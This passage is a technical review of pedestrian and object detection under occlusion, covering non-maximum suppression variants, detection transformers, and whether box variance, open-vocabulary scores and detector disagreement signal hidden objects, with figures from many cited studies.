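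Two pedestrians at the same height in an image each have a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. If the boxes are offset horizontally by 12 pixels, they overlap across 28 pixels and together span 52, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 28/52, or 0.54. With an IoU limit of 0.5, non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes the box that scored 0.8. If the offset is 14 pixels, the IoU is 26/54, or 0.48, and NMS keeps both boxes.

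For a shift of d pixels the IoU is (40 − d)/(40 + d), which falls to 0.5 at 13.3 pixels. If these people are 1.7 metres tall, that shift is about 23 centimetres. Two people who appear closer together than this are reported as one, even if the network found both with perfect boxes. In the example, a difference of two pixels changes the outcome, and EuroCity Persons allowed its annotators an error of that size.

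Once the detector deletes a pedestrian's box, it can't report any uncertainty about that pedestrian. The remaining box doesn't show that someone was missed, since the person in front may be fully visible and easy to locate. Only a monitor that looks for missed objects by other means could flag the error.

NMS can also delete two correct boxes and keep a wrong one. Suppose the pedestrians are 14 pixels apart and the network proposes a third box around both. This box is 54 pixels wide and has an IoU of 0.74 with each of the correct boxes. If it scores highest, NMS keeps it and deletes both correct boxes, although NMS would have kept both without it.

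Lin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DETR for Crowd Pedestrian Detection*, counted pairs of people whose boxes overlap with an IoU above 0.5. CrowdHuman averages 2.40 such pairs and 22.6 people per image, while CityPersons averages 0.32 pairs and 6.5 people. If the predicted boxes were perfect, non-maximum suppression (NMS) with a threshold of 0.5 would remove at most one person per pair, or about 11% of people in CrowdHuman and 5% in CityPersons. Real predicted boxes are less exact, so the losses could be higher.

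Raising the limit keeps some neighbouring objects that would otherwise be lost, but it also lets duplicates through. Bodla and colleagues varied the limit for R-FCN, an older detector, on COCO. Average precision at a matching IoU of 0.5 fell from 52.4% with a limit of 0.4 to 48.9% with 0.7 and 43.2% with 0.8. Even a limit of 0.7 would merge the two pedestrians in the example if they stood within 7 pixels of each other.

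### Lowering scores instead of deleting boxes

Soft-NMS keeps the overlapping boxes but reduces their scores. The linear rule multiplies a score by (1 − IoU) once the IoU reaches the limit. The Gaussian rule has no limit and multiplies every remaining score by exp(−IoU²/σ). Bodla and colleagues set σ to 0.5. For the pedestrian 12 pixels away, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.37 with the linear rule and 0.45 with the Gaussian rule.

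Whether this keeps the person depends on the cut-off. A system that discards boxes scoring below 0.5 still loses them. With the Gaussian rule and a cut-off of 0.4, the system keeps them, but it would also keep a duplicate box with the same score and overlap.

The Gaussian rule also lowers scores that ordinary NMS would leave unchanged. The pedestrian 14 pixels away drops from 0.8 to 0.50. Reductions multiply, so three higher-scoring neighbours, each with an IoU of 0.3, lower a score of 0.8 to 0.47. This can help remove bad boxes. In one street photograph, a wide box around several people fell below the cut-off because it overlapped many better boxes. But the score for a real person in the middle of a group falls in the same way. After Soft-NMS, a score of 0.45 may belong to a clearly visible person with a close neighbour or to a vague shape standing alone, so the score is a poor measure of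 the detector's uncertainty.

Soft-NMS needs no retraining. On COCO it raised average precision, averaged over several matching thresholds, from 31.1% to 32.4% for R-FCN and from 24.4% to 25.5% for Faster R-CNN. Recall among the 100 highest-scoring detections rose much more, from 43.6% to 52.0% for R-FCN, presumably because many of the recovered objects rank low. The improvements were largest, at 3 to 6 points, for zebras, sheep and other animals that stand in herds.

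### Telling neighbours from duplicates

A fixed limit is the same for an empty pavement and a packed crossing. Adaptive NMS (2019) has the network predict how crowded each part of the image is and adjusts the limit to match. In the CrowdHuman results that Lin and colleagues list, it raised the recall of Faster R-CNN from 90.2% to 91.3% but lowered average precision from 85.0% to 84.7%. This is roughly what one would expect if a looser limit keeps some people who would otherwise be missed but also lets some duplicates through.

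*NMS by Representative Region* (2020) compares the visible parts of two people instead of their full-extent boxes. In the 12-pixel example, the visible box is 40 pixels wide for the person in front and 12 pixels wide for the person behind. These boxes don't overlap, so NMS keeps both. It can still remove duplicates, because two visible boxes on the same person overlap heavily. Together with network changes for detecting both full and visible boxes, the method raised recall on CrowdHuman by 4.85 points and cut the miss rate by 2.71 points from a baseline of 46.28%.

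This method requires annotations of visible parts, and it still fails for some arrangements. If a person whose box is 60 pixels wide stands directly behind someone whose box is 40 pixels wide and is visible on both sides, the visible box of the person behind spans the full 60 pixels. The IoU is then 0.67, and NMS deletes one of the two detections.

Another design, which *Selecting Learnable Training Samples is All DETRs Need in Crowded Pedestrian Detection* (2023) describes briefly, lets one candidate region predict two objects and exempts the pair from suppressing each other. The first object's box therefore can't remove the second's, however much they overlap. However, the network has to learn when to leave the second prediction empty, and it can't predict a third object from the same region.

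### Putting box variance into the score

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DensePed-Lite*, change the scores that NMS uses. They start from YOLOv11n, a small, fast detector, whose output for each box edge is a distribution over possible positions. The variance of this distribution measures how uncertain the edge is. Their score is

sigmoid(S + f − λ · Var)

where S is the raw class score, f is a learned function of the highest values in the distribution, Var is the variance and λ is a weight that the network learns in training. The sigmoid function turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Leaving f aside, a raw score of 1.39 gives 0.80. If λ · Var is 1, the result drops to 0.60, and if it is 2, to 0.35.

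This helps against merged boxes because a box around both pedestrians can score lower than the two correct boxes if its sides are uncertain. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the better correct box and deletes the merged one. It also keeps the other correct box when the pedestrians are 14 pixels apart. At 12 pixels it still deletes the box of the person behind, because changing the ranking doesn't change how much the two correct boxes overlap.

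The variance penalty may also make partly hidden pedestrians more likely to be suppressed, although Wang and colleagues expect their score to protect them. A partly hidden person should have a more uncertain box than a fully visible one, and the variance term can only lower that box's score.

DensePed-Lite has two further parts. The first scans the network's internal image features in two orders, so an obstacle that blocks useful context along one path may not block it along the other. The second stabilizes the features from coarse and fine image scales and checks them for consistency before combining them.

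On CrowdHuman, the complete network raised recall from 67.8% to 71.3%, precision from 83.8% to 85.8% and average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 79.2% to 80.9%. It also needed less computation than YOLOv11n, 5.5 billion operations per image instead of 6.3 billion. Wang and colleagues claim the best accuracy among very small detectors, but their own comparison has Hyper-YOLO-n slightly ahead on CrowdHuman, at 81.0%, with 9.7 billion operations. On CityPersons they tested the score in steps:

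| Version | Average precision (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11n | 59.6 | 51.3 | 76.0 |
| Score with f only | 60.4 | 51.9 | 76.8 |
| Variance added, λ not learned | 60.8 | 52.1 | 77.1 |
| Variance added, λ learned | 61.3 | 52.5 | 77.6 |
| Complete DensePed-Lite | 62.1 | 52.9 | 79.7 |

The variance term with a learned weight therefore accounts for 0.9 of the 2.5 points gained. These figures are averages over three training runs, measured on 500 validation images and reported without a spread, so the smaller gains could be partly due to chance.

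Added singly, the new score, the double scan and the consistency check gained 1.7, 0.6 and 0.9 points, a total of 3.2, but the complete network gained only 2.5. The three parts therefore seem to overlap in what they fix, although Wang and colleagues say that the parts reinforce one another. They give no results by occlusion level, and their claim that the gains concentrate on occluded people rests on example images. The network is a better small detector, but the results do not yet show that box variance helps it detect hidden pedestrians.

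### One-to-one matching

Detection transformers avoid NMS by learning not to produce duplicates. The original, DETR (2020), has a fixed number of queries, typically a few hundred, and each query outputs one box with class probabilities, including a probability for "background". During training, an algorithm pairs queries with annotated objects one to one, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error in class and box. Unpaired queries are trained to predict "background", so if two queries predict boxes for the same pedestrian, training penalizes one of them.

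To suppress duplicate detections, queries have to influence one another. They do so through self-attention, a layer that updates each query using the values of the others. *MDS-DETR* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out that self-attention treats the queries as an unordered set, so two identical queries go through the same calculations and get the same score, and the layer can't keep one and drop the other.

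Their remedy sorts the queries by score and lets each query use information only from those with higher scores. They tested this on COCO with a network whose first five layers learn to produce several boxes per object and whose sixth learns one-to-one matching. After the fifth layer, average precision was 11.4% without NMS and 49.7% with it. After the sixth, it was 49.8% without NMS and 49.6% with it, so a single layer had learned to remove duplicate boxes about as well as NMS. But COCO contains far less overlap than crowd datasets, and the test doesn't show how well the layer preserves separate boxes for objects that are close together.

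Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, found that a network trained with one-to-one matching gives one prediction per object a calibrated score and pushes the scores of the others towards zero, although their boxes stay accurate. The network may therefore still output a box for a hidden neighbouring object, but if the score is low, that box would be hard to tell from a suppressed duplicate.

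In crowds, the first transformer detectors had higher miss rates than the detectors they were meant to replace. When Lin and colleagues trained three detectors on CrowdHuman, the average miss rate was 50.4% for Faster R-CNN, 80.6% for DETR and 54.0% for Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR that trains faster. Deformable DETR found more people in total than Faster R-CNN, with a recall of 92.5% against 90.2%. Its miss rate was still higher because that measure allows few false positives, and too many of Deformable DETR's false positives had high scores.

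Lin and colleagues traced part of the problem to the queries' starting positions. Training spreads these evenly over the image, but people cluster, so in dense groups some people had no query while others had more than three. They also found that 35% of the image positions a query used were outside its own person's box, and 70% of those were on someone nearby. Mixing two people's features this way could easily misplace or merge their boxes.

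Using 1,000 queries instead of 400 reduced the miss rate from 54.0% to 49.4%. Keeping 400 queries but making the last three layers sample only points inside the current box reduced it to 47.0%. The full design, which also learns from boxes around people's visible parts, reached 44.4%.

Researchers disagree about why transformers raise false alarms in crowds. *Ranking-based Adaptive Query Generation for DETRs in Crowded Pedestrian Detection* (2023) reports two earlier explanations, that queries in a crowd extract nearly the same features and that the matching assigns labels the queries can't learn. It adds a third, the number of queries. *Dense Object Detection Based on De-homogenized Queries* (2025) attributes both duplicates and missed people to similar queries, which fits the symmetry that Lee and colleagues describe. Two people who overlap closely tend to produce similar queries, and the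 network must distinguish this case from two queries for the same person. NMS must make the same distinction, but the transformer can use the image to do so. *CrowdQuery* (2025) provides further evidence by feeding an estimate of crowd density into the queries, much as Adaptive NMS uses density to set its limit.

### How miss rates grow with occlusion

Better handling of duplicates can recover only people whom the network has found in the first place. For heavily hidden people that is often not the case. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, collected average miss rates on CityPersons for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. Their comparison stops at detectors from 2022:

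| Detector | At least 90% visible | 65–90% visible | Less than 65% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepLoss (2018) | 6.3% | 13.4% | 52.9% |
| CSP (2019) | 7.3% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| NOH-NMS (2020) | 6.6% | 11.2% | 53.0% |
| BGCNet (2020) | 6.1% | 8.0% | 43.9% |
| F2DNet (2022) | not given | not given | 32.6% |

RepLoss, which was designed for crowds, missed heavily hidden people more than eight times as often as almost fully visible ones. NOH-NMS, a refined form of suppression, had no better a miss rate for heavily hidden people. This makes sense if suppression removed few of those people, and CityPersons has few strongly overlapping pairs. Cascade R-CNN, a general-purpose detector, missed 36.9% of heavily hidden people, a lower rate than several specialized designs. Small differences between detectors mean little, since Lin and colleagues report 56.9% for RepLoss while Feifel and colleagues report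 52.9%.

Occlusion also raises the miss rate on other datasets, though their figures aren't directly comparable. On EuroCity Persons, the miss rate was roughly four times as high for heavily hidden pedestrians as for lightly hidden ones. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector tested on KITTI missed 3% of visible pedestrians and 27% of largely occluded ones. The effect also depends on which part of the body is hidden, but *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found that hiding any of the joints it examined, from ankle to head, significantly raised the miss rate of detectors trained on CityPersons.

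CrowdHuman results usually cover all people together, whatever their visibility. They show how far detection in crowds has come since the first baseline:

| Method on CrowdHuman | Average precision (%) | Average miss rate (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (original baseline) | 85.0 | 50.4 | 90.2 |
| Representative region (2020) | 89.3 | 43.3 | 93.3 |
| Lin and colleagues, with visible boxes (2020) | 90.1 | 44.4 | 94.0 |
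| De-homogenized queries (2025) | 93.6 | 39.2 | not given |

DensePed-Lite's 80.9% doesn't belong in this table. Wang and colleagues measured only 78.6% for Faster R-CNN on the same dataset, so their test conditions must differ.

The transformer that Lin and colleagues designed has a recall of 94.0%, which leaves 6% of people without a matching box, yet its average miss rate is 44.4%. The figures differ because recall counts every box the detector outputs, however low its score, whereas the miss rate averages over score cut-offs that allow at most one false positive per image. Most of the people who count as missed therefore do have a box, but its score is in the same range as those of false positives. A better uncertainty estimate could help separate these boxes from the false positives, but it can't recover the 6% of people who have no matching box.

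A low miss rate for nearby pedestrians may not cover occluded ones. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors and looked at people who were clearly visible and within about 22 metres, the distance they calculated for emergency braking from 30 km/h. With a low enough score cut-off, no detector missed more than 0.29% of these people, although even the best produced about one false alarm for every two images. But the group excludes anyone substantially occluded, so a child stepping out from between parked cars ten metres ahead would not be counted.

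## Does reported uncertainty rise as an object becomes hidden?

An uncertainty estimate can separate low-scoring boxes on hidden people from false alarms only if it changes when people are hidden. Experiments disagree on whether it does, mostly because they measured different quantities. The predicted variance of a box tends to grow as more of the object is hidden. A score for whether a named kind of object is in the image may not change at all. Disagreement among models can fall to zero when none of them detects the object.

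### Box variance and occlusion grade

Kraus and Dietmayer tested box variance most directly. They modified YOLOv3 to predict a variance for each of its four box outputs, added dropout, and trained it on day and night images from EuroCity Persons. For every annotated person in the daytime validation images, they took the one predicted box that the training rules would have assigned to that person and correlated its variance with the annotators' four occlusion grades. The correlation r is 0 when there is no linear relation and 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line.

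YOLOv3 starts from nine anchor sizes, and the results differ a lot between them:

| Anchor | Boxes | r for width variance | r for height variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 0.070 | −0.005 |
| 2 | 408 | 0.359 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 828 | 0.490 | 0.383 |
| 4 | 1,821 | 0.499 | 0.202 |
| 5 | 2,668 | 0.474 | 0.239 |
| 6 | 3,252 | 0.466 | 0.349 |
| 7 | 5,635 | 0.392 | 0.445 |
| 8 | 5,825 | 0.254 | 0.371 |
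| 9 | 3,936 | 0.025 | 0.140 |

Even the highest value, 0.50, is modest for a warning signal. If half the people are hidden and half are visible, and the variance follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the best cut-off puts 28% of people in the wrong group when r is 0.5 and 40% when r is 0.25. Guessing would put 50% in the wrong group.

The correlations are weakest for the first and last anchors. The result for anchor 1 comes from only 164 boxes, so chance could explain it. Anchor 9 has 3,936 boxes, but its width variance still has almost no relation to occlusion, and the reason isn't clear.

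Kraus and Dietmayer attribute the correlation to how people label the images. Boxes in EuroCity Persons cover a person's full extent, including hidden parts, so annotators estimate where those parts end, and the network is trained to predict their estimates. Where its predictions are often far off, a larger variance keeps the loss low. The variance therefore reflects both the real variety of hidden bodies and the spread of the annotators' guesses. If every annotator placed hidden feet by the same rule of thumb, the network could learn the rule and predict a small variance, even though the image still wouldn't show the feet.

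By the same reasoning, a detector trained on boxes around visible parts should be less likely to report a large variance for a half-hidden person. A low variance would be correct for the box it predicts, but would not measure uncertainty about the rest of the body.

Some increase in variance is justified when the box is meant to cover the whole person, because large errors become more common as more of the person is hidden. In *Occlusion for Free*, which used YOLOv8 on KITTI, the median height of the predicted boxes was within about 1% of the annotated height at every occlusion grade. But 15% of the boxes on largely hidden people were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% for visible people.

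Kraus and Dietmayer found no correlation between occlusion and epistemic uncertainty, which they estimated from 50 dropout passes. This fits the view that ordinary occlusion causes aleatoric uncertainty.

Kraus and Dietmayer measured uncertainty about an object's presence as the mutual information of the objectness score. This measure was misleading, because it was highest at the centres of real objects and very low across the background. They think this happened because the training data contains far more background than objects, which makes the objectness output very confident on background. If the network mistakes a person for background, the uncertainty could therefore be very low.

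The box variances are also on different scales for different anchor sizes, because each size has its own outputs and the detector works like nine models that share most of their weights. A heavily hidden person at one anchor size can have a lower variance than a fully visible person at another. In that case, a single cut-off for the whole detector would flag the visible person instead of the hidden one. The designer would have to calibrate the variances or set a separate cut-off for each anchor size.

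### Occlusion, object type and distance

In *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on KITTI and BDD100K with EfficientDet, a small and fast detector. They averaged the four predicted standard deviations of each box and compared the averages across occlusion labels. KITTI labels objects as fully visible, less than half hidden or more than half hidden, while BDD100K labels them only as "visible" or "occluded".

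Uncertainty rose with occlusion on both datasets, but less on BDD100K. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues attributed the weaker result to traffic lights and signs. The detector's uncertainty was about twice as high for these as for other classes, and annotators had marked 56,568 of them as visible and only 5,040 as occluded, so they raised the average for visible objects. Without these two classes, average uncertainty was 34% lower for visible objects than for occluded ones, and 40% lower after calibration. These averages don't show how many individual objects an uncertainty cut-off would correctly sort into visible and occluded.

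Distance could produce a similar difference. In the same experiment, objects that covered fewer pixels had higher uncertainty. In the KITTI test images used in *Occlusion for Free*, occluded pedestrians were 16.9 metres away on average and visible ones 13.2 metres. Ranking those pedestrians by true distance alone separated heavily hidden from visible ones with an AUROC of 0.624. A signal that responded only to distance would therefore appear to detect occlusion weakly.

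Comparing objects at similar distances can rule this out. *Occlusion for Free* did so for its own signal, the mismatch between two estimates of a pedestrian's distance. One estimate comes from the height of the full-extent box, which occlusion leaves largely unchanged. The other comes from a depth map, in which the nearest surface inside the box often belongs to whatever is in front of the pedestrian. For one hidden pedestrian, the box height gave 20.8 metres and the depth map gave 13.6 metres. The mismatch separated heavily hidden from visible pedestrians with an AUROC of 0.909 overall and between 0.894 and 0.925 within each of three distance bands, though the nearest band had only ten heavily hidden pedestrians. True distance alone performed close to chance within the bands. For partly hidden pedestrians at all distances, the mismatch had a lower AUROC of 0.775.

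That signal measures whether something is in front of a person, not the error in the box. Still, box variance should also have to pass the distance-band check. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues looked at occlusion and object size separately, so their figures don't show how much of the difference is due to each. This problem affects Kraus and Dietmayer's calculation less, because each anchor handles boxes of similar size, and people of similar height in the image are usually at similar distances.

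Both experiments also used the annotations to choose which outputs to examine. Kraus and Dietmayer took an output for every annotated person, however low its score, and Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues matched detections to the nearest annotation. A car on the road has no annotations, so it can examine only the boxes that pass its score cut-off. Those boxes probably leave out many of the most heavily hidden people, judging by the KITTI miss rates in the previous section.

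Such selection can hide a serious failure. In their review, Feng and colleagues took detectors trained on BDD100K and tested them on Lyft, another driving dataset. For the version that predicted variance, average precision on cars and people fell from 41% to 6%, but the measures of box uncertainty barely changed. They suggest this is likely because they scored only boxes that overlapped an annotation with an IoU of at least 0.7, which excluded the worst boxes.

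### Lidar and missing points

A lidar gets points only from the surfaces its beam reaches, so the far side of a car is occluded even when nothing stands in front of the car. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2018) examined the predicted variance for each corner of the boxes around detected cars. Corners facing the sensor consistently had lower variance than the occluded corners. A variance for each corner is more useful to a planner than one number per box because it shows which part of the position is uncertain.

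Variance also increased with distance in that study. In *Leveraging Heteroscedastic Aleatoric Uncertainties for Robust Real-Time LiDAR 3D Object Detection*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018) found that both distance and occlusion influenced the variance of a detector that uses a bird's-eye view of the point cloud. They expected this because distant and occluded cars return few points.

Human-drawn labels are also less certain where an object is hidden. *Labels Are Not Perfect* (2020) estimated how precisely the lidar points support each labelled box. The nearest corner of a car, which usually has many points, was more reliable than the distant and occluded corners. When a car was highly occluded and only a small part of it returned reflections, the uncertainty was low where there were points and high elsewhere. This supports Kraus and Dietmayer's explanation for camera images, because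 a network trained on such labels learns from targets that are least certain where the object is hidden.

However, a variance that grows with distance and occlusion is not necessarily higher for inaccurate boxes. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* found that aleatoric variance had little relation to how well a box overlapped the true one, but epistemic uncertainty was related to it. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues did find a correlation between aleatoric variance and accuracy on camera images.

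*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) provides more recent and more favourable lidar evidence. Among KITTI detections, the average position error rose steadily with predicted uncertainty, from 0.129 to 0.488. The relation was much looser for individual objects, and the study recommends treating the uncertainty as a statistical indicator rather than a prediction of each object's error. Such an indicator is good enough for choosing a large batch of images to label next, but it is weaker support for deciding whether a particular car extends into the lane.

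For a moving vehicle, the cause of the missing points also matters. A distant car returns more points as the vehicle approaches, but a car hidden behind a van ten metres ahead may return hardly any more until the line of sight changes. The vehicle should therefore respond differently to the same variance in the two cases, but the detector's output doesn't include the cause.

### A named object behind similar objects

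Many robots use open-vocabulary detectors, which take a written name such as "soup can" and return matching image regions, each with a score. A robot can use the score to decide whether to reach for the object or move its camera for a better view. This approach assumes that the score falls when the object is hidden.

Yuanzhi He (2026), in *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, tested this assumption in a simulator. A soup can, a milk carton or a can of tomato sauce stood on a table, with 3, 6, 9 or 12 distractors in an arc between it and the camera. Each combination of target and number of distractors had 25 random scenes. The simulator counted the target's visible pixels without using a detector. The target was classed as visible if at least 40 pixels showed in a 224 by 224 pixel image. This threshold is a fixed number of pixels, so it doesn't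 measure what fraction of the target was visible.

The main results are for Grounding DINO, one of these detectors, which counted as reporting the target when its score exceeded 0.35:

| Distractors | Target visible | Mean score | Target reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.40 | 95% |
| 6 | 100% | 0.39 | 97% |
| 9 | 67% | 0.39 | 95% |
| 12 | 12% | 0.40 | 92% |

The distractors that the detector mistook for the target belonged to the target's category. When the target disappeared, an object that fitted its name was still in view, so the score stayed high. The detection was correct in that the image contained such an object, but it was not the object the robot was supposed to pick up. With 12 distractors, none of the confident boxes matched the target.

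Only 29% of Grounding DINO's confident boxes matched the target even when the target was fully visible, because the boxes tended to enclose the whole cluster. Yuanzhi He therefore also tested OWLv2, another open-vocabulary detector, and SAM 3, which outlines objects and scores whether the named object is present. Both matched the target every time with 3 distractors and never with 12.

Scores tended to fall as visibility decreased for OWLv2 (correlation 0.45) and SAM 3 (0.25), but not for Grounding DINO (0.00). OWLv2's mean score fell from 0.12 to 0.04 as the number of distractors rose from 3 to 12. Its score separated hidden from visible targets with an AUROC of 0.76, while Grounding DINO (0.50) and SAM 3 (0.46) were close to chance.

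Even OWLv2's score was hard to use. Yuanzhi He set its threshold low enough to keep 95% of the scenes with a visible target. At that threshold, OWLv2 still reported the target in 95% of the scenes with 12 distractors. A stricter threshold would reject more hidden targets, but also more visible ones.

Checking whether OWLv2's detection was close to the target's earlier position didn't solve the problem either. This check reached an AUROC of 0.72 when the earlier position was exact and 0.53 when it was off by about ten pixels. The distractors stood directly in front of the target, so a detection on one of them was also close to the target's position. Yuanzhi He doesn't claim that every method based on a single view must fail.

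The result for Grounding DINO held in two further simulations. Across 720 scenes with nine kinds of food and more random placement, its mean score rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.51, while the share of visible targets fell from 52% to 16%. The score depended more on what the object looked like than on how much of it showed. Cream cheese, never visible from the fixed camera, had a mean score of about 0.60, while ketchup, visible in 88% of scenes, had a mean of about 0.39. In a different simulator with cluttered household objects, the correlation between score and visibility was 0.08.

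A control experiment produced the opposite error. Distractors were placed in a ring around the target, which stayed visible to the camera in every scene but one. As the ring filled up, the share of scenes in which Grounding DINO reported the target fell from 100% to about 40%, even though the target was almost never hidden. Clutter alone can therefore lower a score, and anyone who treats a ring of objects as occlusion would mistake this drop for a response to hiding.

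### Real video

Yuanzhi He also ran Grounding DINO on 2,898 frames from 40 clips of DAVIS, a collection of real videos with outlined objects. A frame counted as occluded when the object's visible area fell below 30% of its median for the clip. The score did fall, from 0.73 for fully visible objects to 0.53 in the occluded frames, and its overall correlation with visible area was 0.29. But an object that moves away also covers fewer pixels, so some of the 138 "occluded" frames may show small objects with nothing in front of them.

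The detector reported the object in 99% of the occluded frames, but in 94% of those its box missed the object. In the three clips that contained another object of the same category, the box missed in all 39 occluded frames, which looks like the confusion seen in the simulator. But confusion with a similar object can't be the whole explanation, because the box also missed in 92% of the 99 occluded frames from the six clips with only one object of that category.

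The scoring may partly explain the 94%. A box counts as a match only if its IoU with a box around the visible pixels exceeds 0.5, so when 30% of an object is visible, a detector that correctly outlined the whole object would often fail. The 94% probably includes some boxes that were on the right object. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that the detector had found something else.

### Looking from several sides

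In every scene of the first simulation, at least one of the 24 camera positions showed the target. With 12 distractors, moving the camera to the best position raised the share of visible targets from 12% to 100%. Measured by Grounding DINO's score, the gain was only 8 percentage points, because the detector had already reported the target in most of the original views. A robot that moved its camera only when the score fell below 0.35 would not have moved it in 92% of these scenes.

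A separate test used 40 scenes with a soup can surrounded by five distractors of similar size. From the fixed view, SAM 3 and a depth map could locate the can in 5% of scenes. They could locate it in all 40 when three further views, chosen for their high presence scores, were combined. Grounding DINO's mean score was 0.44 in the fixed view and 0.62 after the camera moved, so the fixed-view score gave little warning that the can was hidden.

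The can could be located, but often not accurately. The combined position was within 10 centimetres of the true one in 58% of scenes and within 8 centimetres in 22%. The median error was 9.8 centimetres, more than the width of an ordinary soup can. In the first simulation, the distractors stood 3.5 to 5.5 centimetres from the target. If the spacing was similar here, a position within 10 centimetres could have been on a neighbouring object.

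The test changed both the choice of views and how they were combined, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also left out the time needed to move the camera, and no robot tried to grasp anything. The gain in visibility is convincing, but the position errors are too large to assume that a gripper would succeed.

### A partly covered stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement between detectors instead. They ran five detectors, two versions of YOLO and three detection transformers, on the same camera images of a stop sign. Unlike the members of a usual deep ensemble, these detectors have different designs, but all were trained on COCO. The researchers used the mean of the five scores as the confidence and the standard deviation as a rough substitute for uncertainty.

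In one simulated scene, a parked ambulance partly covered the sign in clear weather. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needed 25.55 metres to stop. At that distance from the sign, the mean score was almost zero, and it passed the required 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. The five scores differed widely between roughly 25 and 10 metres from the sign. The disagreement did reveal a problem in this case, but much of it appeared when the car was already too close to stop before the sign.

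Two drives on a real road, with a person standing in front of the sign, gave different results. At 10 miles per hour, the five detectors' mean score stayed high from about 28 to 12 metres, then dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres, where their disagreement rose sharply. The score recovered at about 7 metres, just before the 6-metre stopping distance. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign from 39 metres down to the stopping distance of 19 metres, and their mean score and disagreement were both close to zero.

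As the sign becomes harder to see and fewer of the five detectors find it, the standard deviation of their scores necessarily rises and then falls back to zero. Suppose each detector scores the sign 0.9 if it finds it and 0 if it misses it. The standard deviation is zero if all five find the sign, 0.36 if four do, 0.44 if three or two do, 0.36 if one does, and zero again if none do.

Vassilev and colleagues set every score below 0.20 to zero before calculating the mean and standard deviation, which made agreement on a miss more likely. If all five detectors had scored the sign between 0.05 and 0.19, the result would have been perfect agreement that there was no sign.

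They treat a low mean combined with low disagreement as indicating systemic failure. This works in their tests because they know a road sign is there. On an ordinary drive, an empty stretch of road also produces a low mean and low disagreement.

The study covers only one class of object and two drives on a real road, and its simulated weather is simplified. It doesn't report the visible fraction of the sign at each distance. As the car approached, the sign grew larger and the view past the obstacle probably changed, so the results can't be plotted against occlusion alone. The results don't show that speed caused the difference between the two drives, because the person may have hidden a different amount of the sign in each.

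### Why the signals behave differently

Each signal measures something different. Box variance estimates how far off the predicted edges might be, assuming the box contains a real object. If the feet are hidden but the box must still include them, its edges are harder to place, so the variance should increase. Because variance estimates error in the edges, it can also be a better guide to box quality than the confidence score. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty Estimation in Object Detection* describes a test on KITTI in which predicted variance was more strongly related to IoU than confidence was.

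An open-vocabulary score measures how well some region of the image matches a name, so covering one soup can doesn't lower the score if another can is in view. The score might well have fallen if the objects in front had been cereal boxes, but Yuanzhi He leaves distractors of other categories for later work. Box variance wouldn't have solved the problem in these scenes, because the robot could have a precise position for the wrong can: the can in front is fully visible, so a good detector could give its box a very small variance.

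Disagreement between models measures how much the prediction depends on the choice of model. It can be high when a sign is just visible enough for some models to detect. But models can also agree when a pedestrian's feet are hidden or a sign is well hidden, because they all lack the same information.

A single image can therefore produce all three answers at once. Suppose a robot has to pick up a particular can hidden behind a similar one. The score for "soup can" is high, the variance of the box is low, and five detectors agree. These results are reasonable for the can in front, but they don't measure uncertainty about the can behind it. To find out whether the hidden can is there, the robot needs either another view or a record of which object it saw earlier and where.

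## Can a classifier tell when it sees too little to name an object?

A robot looks for another view only if its output shows that the first one was not enough. Class probabilities seem the obvious place to look for this, but in most classifiers they can't express it. The network computes a raw number zₖ for each class it was trained on, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

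pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities that always add up to 1, so the known classes share the whole total however little the image shows. Adding the same amount to every raw score doesn't change the probabilities. Raw scores of 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "rider" give 73% and 27%, and so do 11 and 10. If weak evidence lowers all the raw scores by the same amount, the probabilities won't show that the evidence was weak.

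A nearly even split between classes, which has high entropy, is not a reliable sign of missing evidence either. Suppose 90% of the people in the training images are pedestrians and 10% are riders. A network that detects only that someone is behind a van should give "pedestrian" a probability of 90%, and it will be right nine times out of ten. It might also give 90% when a pair of walking legs is visible. Both scores are calibrated, but the first is just the base rate.

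Many detectors have an extra output for "background". Designers train it on regions without an annotated object, so a high value means nothing of interest is there. If the region shows only a scrap of coat between two vans, a high value would be wrong if a pedestrian is wearing the coat. Some detectors, such as YOLOv3, score each class independently, so every score can be low. But a low score for "pedestrian" could mean either that the region shows something else, such as a hydrant, or that too little of a pedestrian is visible.

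"Unknown" outputs mostly deal with unfamiliar kinds of object. The classifier in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (2018) works down a tree of classes and stops at a broader class if no known subclass fits or if it isn't confident. It could therefore label both a fully visible kangaroo and a half-hidden dog "animal", although it would need new training data to name the kangaroo and another view to name the dog.

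### Removing pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a classifier confident. They masked pixels step by step, each time choosing the pixel whose removal lowered the confidence least. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, fewer than 5% of the pixels (about 50 of 1,024) were enough on average for 99% confidence. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, an older network, Inception v3, needed about 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were at the image border, and in some images of traffic lights they were in the sky.

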